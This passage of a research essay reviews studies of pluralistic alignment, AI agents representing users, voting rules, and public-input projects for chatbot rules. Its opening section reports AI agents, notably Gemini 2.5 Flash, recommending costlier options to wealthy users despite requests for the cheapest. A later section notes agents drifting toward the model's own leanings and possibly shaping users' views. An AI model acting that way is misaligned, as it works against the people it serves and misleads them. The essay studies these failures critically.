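The first two columns don't prove disloyalty. Wealthy travellers may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and an agent that guesses this correctly shows fidelity, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge. But the agents used what they knew about users mostly to recommend expensive options, and much less to save people money. When users didn't mention price, personal information moved flight and insurance recommendations up by 36 percentiles in the price range for wealthy users, and down by only about 2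 for poorer users, which could be chance.

The results in the last column, where users asked for the cheapest flight, are much harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that cost $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, and it rarely told users that it had considered anything besides price. The $208 is the difference between the two groups, although the paper's discussion describes it as the amount above the cheapest option. The other two models mostly followed the instruction. The evidence for clear disloyalty is strong for Gemini and weak for the other two, although even a $20 difference is hard to justify when both users asked for the same thing.

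Users can partly prevent this by setting a maximum price, which almost eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent with a profile of its user may take "cheapest" to mean "cheapest for someone like you", which it can't do with "under $150".

Hiding information is less reliable. Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the flight gap to about $10 to $20 for the capable models. But blocking employment information instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, probably because the model relied more on the financial information it still had.

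The agents also worked out people's wealth from their emails. When they had the full inbox but no profile, the flight gap was still about a third as large, on average, as with a profile. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open the whole inbox. This is probably because agents open the emails about money first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed the same pattern, opened those first in 97% of trials with a two-email limit, so it saw no other emails that might have offset them.

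This makes it harder to improve fidelity by giving agents more information about their owners. The agents in Project Swap needed more of it, but the agents in these tests used it to decide what their owners could afford. GPT-5-nano was an exception. It read the financial information, but its recommendations hardly changed, which suggests that developers can train agents to take in such information without acting on it.

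The users were invented, each was either rich or poor, and each made a single request, so we don't know how large the effect is for real customers. The agents had neutral instructions, and no airline or insurer had paid for the steering. A company that earned a commission on each sale would have less reason to correct the steering.

### Sending an agent to a discussion

When people have to agree on a policy, an agent can take part in the discussion for its owner. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google DeepMind in which each agent interviews the person it represents and then debates with the other agents. In each round, every agent sends one message, and then a separate AI, the Policy Writer, revises a draft of the policy.

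They first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people, in which the agents wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. Each discussion ended at the earliest possible round because everyone already agreed. Agents may agree so quickly because each side can read its own view into a general statement. The researchers therefore switched to a task where a gain for one goal is a loss for another. The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their own data.

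In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting such a budget, in random order.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | gave an interview, after which an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | gave an interview, after which one AI wrote the policy | 6.1 |

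Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The fairness figure is convincing, since people rated the agents almost as fair as direct discussion, and the remaining difference could be chance. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The 68% matches the questionnaire people filled in after each process, in which the agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The agents closed 58% of the gap when people compared the three processes at the end, and 40% in ratings during the process.

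In "direct discussion", the participant was also the only human among AI agents. None of the participants discussed the budget with other people. When the researchers asked whether they would prefer to do that or be represented by an agent, they split evenly.

People mostly thought their agent had represented them accurately, yet they still preferred direct discussion. Perceived accuracy explained little of this preference, which was almost as strong after the researchers controlled for it. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Some people evidently want to take part themselves, which an agent can't offer however well it knows them. Others were glad of their agent's help because they found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in a direct discussion.

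### Who gets their way

Anthis and colleagues ran another 5,947 discussions with simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. They compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted. If someone wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the two budgets are 80% similar, because 20% of the money is not where that person wanted it.

People got closer to their preferred budget if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state exact numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later in the round or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had the least. Relying on logical arguments rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

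Agents that stated their person's real numbers had more influence than agents that exaggerated them, and agents that gave no numbers had the least. People could still gain influence by choosing a long-winded or stubborn agent, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about that kind of manipulation.

In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions had no clear effect. One reason may be that thousands of simulated discussions can reveal effects too small to show up among 69 people. The situations also differ. A seller can ignore a stubborn buyer and wait for another, but agents in a discussion can't leave. The Policy Writer has to produce a budget from what they write, so a long message gives it more material for one side.

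Participants also had reason to want a stubborn agent. Those whose agents were less cooperative, and so argued harder for them, viewed being represented by an agent more favorably relative to direct discussion. One person with a more accommodating agent felt that it had been "steamrolled". If everyone chooses a stubborn agent, nobody gains an advantage and agreement becomes harder, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

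Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak and letting it choose when. They haven't tested this, and it would do nothing about differences between models. Requiring everyone's agent to use the same model would remove those differences, but would give the company behind the model a part in every discussion.

### When the agent helps form the preference

So far, fidelity has meant matching a preference the person already has. But many people have no firm view on how to divide an AI safety budget until someone asks them. The agent's interview may then shape their opinion while recording it, because the agent chooses which questions to ask and which options to mention.

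People also change their minds during discussions, which is one reason to hold them. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. Some of this change may be inconsistency, since people who divide a budget twice may give slightly different numbers even without a discussion in between.

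Suppose Otto wants to spend 40% of the budget on limiting surveillance, and after the discussion wants to spend 30%. An agent that held out for 40% stuck to Otto's original view but ignored arguments that Otto would have accepted. An agent that settled for 30% may have correctly predicted Otto's change of mind, or it may have given in too easily and then persuaded Otto that 30% was right. Otto would be equally satisfied either way, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't distinguish the two cases. *Constructive Alignment* raises this problem about systems that teach their users to want what the systems provide.

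A better test would randomly assign people agents with different leanings and see whether people's opinions shift toward their agent's. If Otto ends up at 30% with one agent and 50% with another after hearing the same facts, neither agent simply represented a view that Otto already had. Otto could still decide which view to keep after hearing the best arguments for both.

Small influences of this kind matter more if many people use the same model. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as a debate went on. If a million people each had a personal agent running on the same model, the agents could all push the decision in the same direction.

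## Whose preferences count, and who chooses the rule

Before people can vote, train a reward model or send agents to negotiate, somebody has to decide whose preferences to collect, what to ask, and how to combine the answers. These choices can settle the result in advance. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of a city that is considering more car-free streets. Suppose 60% of its 100,000 residents are in favour, but 20% of the 50,000 commuters who drive in from the suburbs are. If only residents vote, the proposal passes with 60%. If commuters vote too, it fails with 47%. The city can't settle this by voting on whether commuters may vote, because it would first have to decide whether commuters can take part in that vote.

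### Who answers, and what they answer

Conitzer and colleagues divide the design of such a process into four questions: who gives input, in what form, about which options, and how the system combines it. Ideally, the input would come from everyone the AI system affects. But small children and animals need others to speak for them, and there are usually too many people to ask them all. A developer could draw a random sample, as some countries do for citizens' assemblies. People could also elect representatives, or each pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on. In practice, developers have mostly recruited people through crowdwork websites and contractors.

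Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, calculates how large a random sample has to be. Each data point is one person's answer to one yes/no question, with both the person and the question drawn at random. The AI system can adopt any policy from a limited set, and we want each policy's agreement with the sample to be within ε of its agreement with the whole population. For this to hold with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

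(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers, where c is a constant and d measures how flexible the set of policies is. More flexible systems need more answers because they can fit the quirks of a sample. Halving the error takes a little over four times as many. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so in principle a modest sample can stand for a whole country.

The formula works only if the sample is random. Collecting more answers on the same website doesn't make up for the people who never use it. The formula also measures average agreement, which can hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts correctly that half of all people prefer A, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Developers can check each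 group separately, but the more finely they divide people, the fewer answers they have for each group.

Conitzer and colleagues want people's input to be natural to give, informative, and usable in training. Asking people to rank neural networks by inspecting their weights would be neither natural nor informative. Asking them to sort responses alphabetically would be easy but would reveal nothing about their values. They suggest letting people choose between rankings, ratings and written comments, which a language model would convert into a common format. This would suit people who find rankings unnatural, but the language model would then interpret everyone's input.

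The same ballots from the same people can produce different results under different voting rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins the Borda count, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, which the ranked pairs method breaks by ignoring the narrowest majority, so B wins. Anyone who could choose the rule after seeing the ballots could therefore choose the winner, and Arrow's theorem means no perfect rule exists to settle the choice.

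### Fair principles instead of the true morality

Gabriel argues against trying to avoid disputes over procedures by finding the correct morality and building it into AI. First, every major moral theory, at least in Western philosophy, either has consequences that seem clearly wrong or leaves too many questions open. Second, even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else, because people who reason carefully still reach different moral views. Building AI on one doctrine would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination if the technology were powerful enough.

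Gabriel proposes looking instead for principles that people with different moralities can all accept as fair. People only have to agree on principles for AI, and they may do so for different reasons. The proposal starts from the moral assumption that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that a religious elite should rule will not accept this, so the proposal isn't neutral between all moralities, but it excludes far fewer people than any single doctrine would.

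Gabriel describes three routes to such principles. One is to build on what people already agree about, above all human rights. Some people support these rights because they think human life is sacred, and others because they think the rights prevent suffering. But the most widely supported rights are mostly prohibitions. A ban on violence doesn't help an AI system decide which patients or projects to put first. A right to health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept it. Published AI guidelines have a similar problem. Jobin and colleagues compared 84 of them in 2019 and found agreement on principles such as fairness and transparency, but not on what these meant. Some people consider a system fair if it is unbiased, while others also consider who gains and who loses from the technology. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, South and Central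 America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another way to choose the rule is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". We imagine people choosing principles without knowing who they are or what they believe, so that nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. But someone has to work out what these people would choose, and experts disagree. Rawls concluded that they would give priority to the worst-off, whereas Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average utility. The answer may also depend on the kind of AI, since a personal assistant and a system that runs a welfare office need different rules.

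The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or through voting and public debate. A vote can give principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment can't, because people have really endorsed them. But somebody has to choose the voting method, decide who is eligible, and say whether individuals or countries vote, and a vote on these matters would need rules of its own. Gabriel answers that people can use public discussion to compare the proposals and build support for a good one, even if no perfect one exists. In practice, a body that already has the power to decide, such as a parliament or a company, settles these questions. This is less arbitrary if people have good reasons to accept that body's authority, which is easier to argue for an elected parliament than for a company.

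Real votes and existing agreements also reflect the mistakes of their time. Many past societies accepted serious injustices, and ours may be doing so too. Gabriel therefore warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. This is a reason to make any agreed principles easy to revise.

### When people can have different answers

People don't have to agree on everything. One user can have a formal assistant and another a chatty one, and neither is worse off. But all cars have to keep to the same side of the road, or everyone would be in danger. Many questions have both a shared and an individual side. A city has to make one decision about its streets, for example, but a chatbot can discuss them differently with different residents.

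*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. The table applies them to the car-free streets, using Wu and Bodhwani's invented figures.

| Form of pluralism | What the model answers | A risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | all the reasonable positions: expand widely, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are | presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one |
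| Steerable | what follows from a given perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility | stereotyping the people who hold it |
| Distributional | each position as often as people hold it, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | repeating harmful views because they are common |

The first form is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Each form leaves the developer to decide which positions are reasonable, which perspectives the model may adopt, or which population it should match.

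A distributional model is useful for predicting survey results but less suitable for giving advice, because someone who asks once gets a single position at random, perhaps the one with 20% support, and may not learn that there are others. An Overton answer avoids this, but it only describes the disagreement, so the city still has to decide what to do.

There is much less research on Overton pluralism than on distributional or steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a form of pluralism and the real people whose views the model should reflect. Some papers covered several combinations, which gave 18 distributional cases, 16 steerable and four Overton. All four Overton cases concerned whole populations, so there is little evidence on whether answers meant to cover every reasonable view include those of a particular country or minority. Producing such answers is getting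 easier. An earlier system combined a main model with several community-specific models and needed another model to summarise the results, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself.

Researchers disagree about whether personalisation belongs on this list. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a kind of steerable pluralism in which the perspective is one user's. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. This distinction is useful because a chatbot could satisfy all its users and still represent a society badly if most of them came from the same part of it.

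### Offering several responses

A chatbot could also give several responses and let the user pick one. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) compare a chatbot that draws k responses independently from one policy with a rival that gives a single response. The chatbot wins if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's. They prove that, for every k, there is a policy that wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival. This guarantees a win rate of at least 50% with one response, 75% with three, and 90% with nine.

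The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player names a response, and a player wins if a random user prefers that player's response to all the others. Suppose all the players use the same policy and none could win more often by switching to another. At most one player can win, and all have the same chance, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The rival is equivalent to a player who has switched, so it can't beat the other k responses more often than that.

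No method can guarantee more, because if people rank a huge number of possible responses at random, a new response has a 1 in k + 1 chance of being better than all k others, no matter how carefully someone chose them.

Current training methods can waste the extra responses. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, Nash learning always gives A, and a user who asks for nine responses gets A nine times. In the game for k = 2, the policy gives A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. Two draws then include the favourite response for 76% of users, compared with 60% under Nash learning. The other 24% get their less preferred response both times. A model that produced both responses together could give one of each, but Cai and Zheng point out that such models are harder to train and slower to run.

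The guarantee doesn't account for how much people care. With three responses, it doesn't protect a response that fewer than a quarter of users like best, even if those users need it badly. Reading nine answers is also a lot of work. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could choose for the user, but it would have to predict the user's preferences well.

A more basic limitation is that only the user's preference counts. Suppose a navigation assistant offers three routes, and the driver picks a shortcut past a school to save two minutes. The driver is happy, but the children and their parents had no say in the choice. Offering more routes could make this worse, because one of them is more likely to suit the driver at other people's expense. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for fake reviews may be delighted with the result, but the reviews harm the people who read them. Such cases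 need limits that apply to every user, and people will disagree about where those limits should be.

### Asking the public

Researchers have started to test whether ordinary people can help set such limits. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used an AI system called the Habermas Machine to write joint statements for groups of people who disagreed about political questions.

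| Project | Who took part | What they did | How the project combined their input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | proposed principles and voted on them | kept the principles with high support in both of two opinion groups |
| OpenAI | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts | turned disagreements with the Model Spec into proposals for internal review |
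| Tessler and colleagues | 5,734 UK residents, mostly in groups of about five | wrote opinions, then criticised a draft statement | predicted how each person would rank possible statements and held a simulated election |

Huang and colleagues used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything off topic, which left 275 statements. Software divided the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did.

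Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller has 80% support overall but scores only 0.48. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56, so it ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it. The cut-off of 0.723 meant that at least 72% of each group had to agree. That is stricter than a simple majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The method protects only the groups that the software finds, so a minority of 10% spread evenly across both groups could still lose every vote.

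Anthropic set the cut-off so that the public's list, or "constitution", would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the constitution it was using for Claude.

### Did the input change the models?

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can. They trained two models using a method in which an AI judges responses by a constitution, a set of written principles. The models differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often said what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

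The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models scored almost the same in language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. They did answer some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other refused to answer.

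On political questions, the public's model matched the opinions of Americans slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People who choose the rules for a chatbot may therefore not want one that shares their views, yet a test of distributional pluralism would count the weaker match as a failure. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so their results show that public input changed the model, but not that the model behaved as the participants had asked.

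OpenAI's project provides less evidence about behaviour, because it reported changes to the Model Spec but no comparison of models trained with and without them. The company had a reasoning model use the Model Spec to rank the same responses that participants ranked, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the reasoning model's earlier training had included data on human preferences. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

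The Habermas Machine changed people's opinions instead of a model's behaviour. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus, not professionals. The machine's statements averaged 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

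Groups were less divided after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so this equals one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Agreement did not rise in a separate test where people only read and rated each other's opinions. But there were signs of a similar effect when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so mediation may matter more than the AI.

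Minority members made up 29% of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first drafts, which matched their share of the group, and 0.36 in the versions revised after criticism. Participants still moved towards the majority's view more often than away from it.

### Did the participants represent the people affected?

None of the projects asked everyone its results could affect. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match it by race. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, though those people may still have to deal with a chatbot at their bank or their doctor's surgery. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, and although they lived in 19 countries, about a third were in the United States.

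Tessler and colleagues recruited most of their participants online, then repeated the experiment with 200 people representative of the UK by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements caused the shifts. However, participants didn't hear the expert evidence that a real citizens' assembly would. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group shares a mistaken belief, the joint statement may repeat it.

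Choosing representative participants isn't enough if an AI system misreads some of them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that the Habermas Machine relies on predicted rankings, which may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. Everyone has one vote in the simulated election, but the machine may cast these people's votes for the wrong statement. The essay suggests accounting for the uncertainty of each prediction, which would help but would not remove a bias in the predictions. Participants could also correct such errors by voting on the final statements themselves, as they did in the experiments.

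The essay also discusses the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of including many people, giving them equal influence and having them think carefully at the same time. Elections achieve the first two, and citizens' assemblies achieve the last two. AI mediation might achieve all three, since a newer language model could read a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues tested it only in small groups. AI mediation may also deprive people of something they gain from meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

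### Who has the last word

In OpenAI's project, the public had the least influence over the most important rules. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI says that the higher a rule ranks, the less likely it is to adopt a change to it. Researchers chose the prompts, and participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the proposals matched what they had meant. The project also focused on preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

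A company can have good reasons to overrule the public. Participants judged single responses, and a response that seems fine on its own can be dangerous if a model gives it to millions of people. For example, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether more permissive rules would allow mass manipulation. But the company making this judgement also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Developments in 2026 have not changed who decides. In January, Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the company calls it a description of "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, about 50 times as many people as took part in writing the public constitution.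 It asked about their hopes and fears for AI, and 64% feared that it would eliminate jobs, but a developer can't determine from that fear which response a chatbot should give.

An older case shows that the people affected can change an algorithm already in use. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the American system for allocating donated kidneys might be unfair to older people and to some demographic groups. Patients, doctors and other experts debated the trade-offs in several rounds of public consultation, and the resulting algorithm weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.
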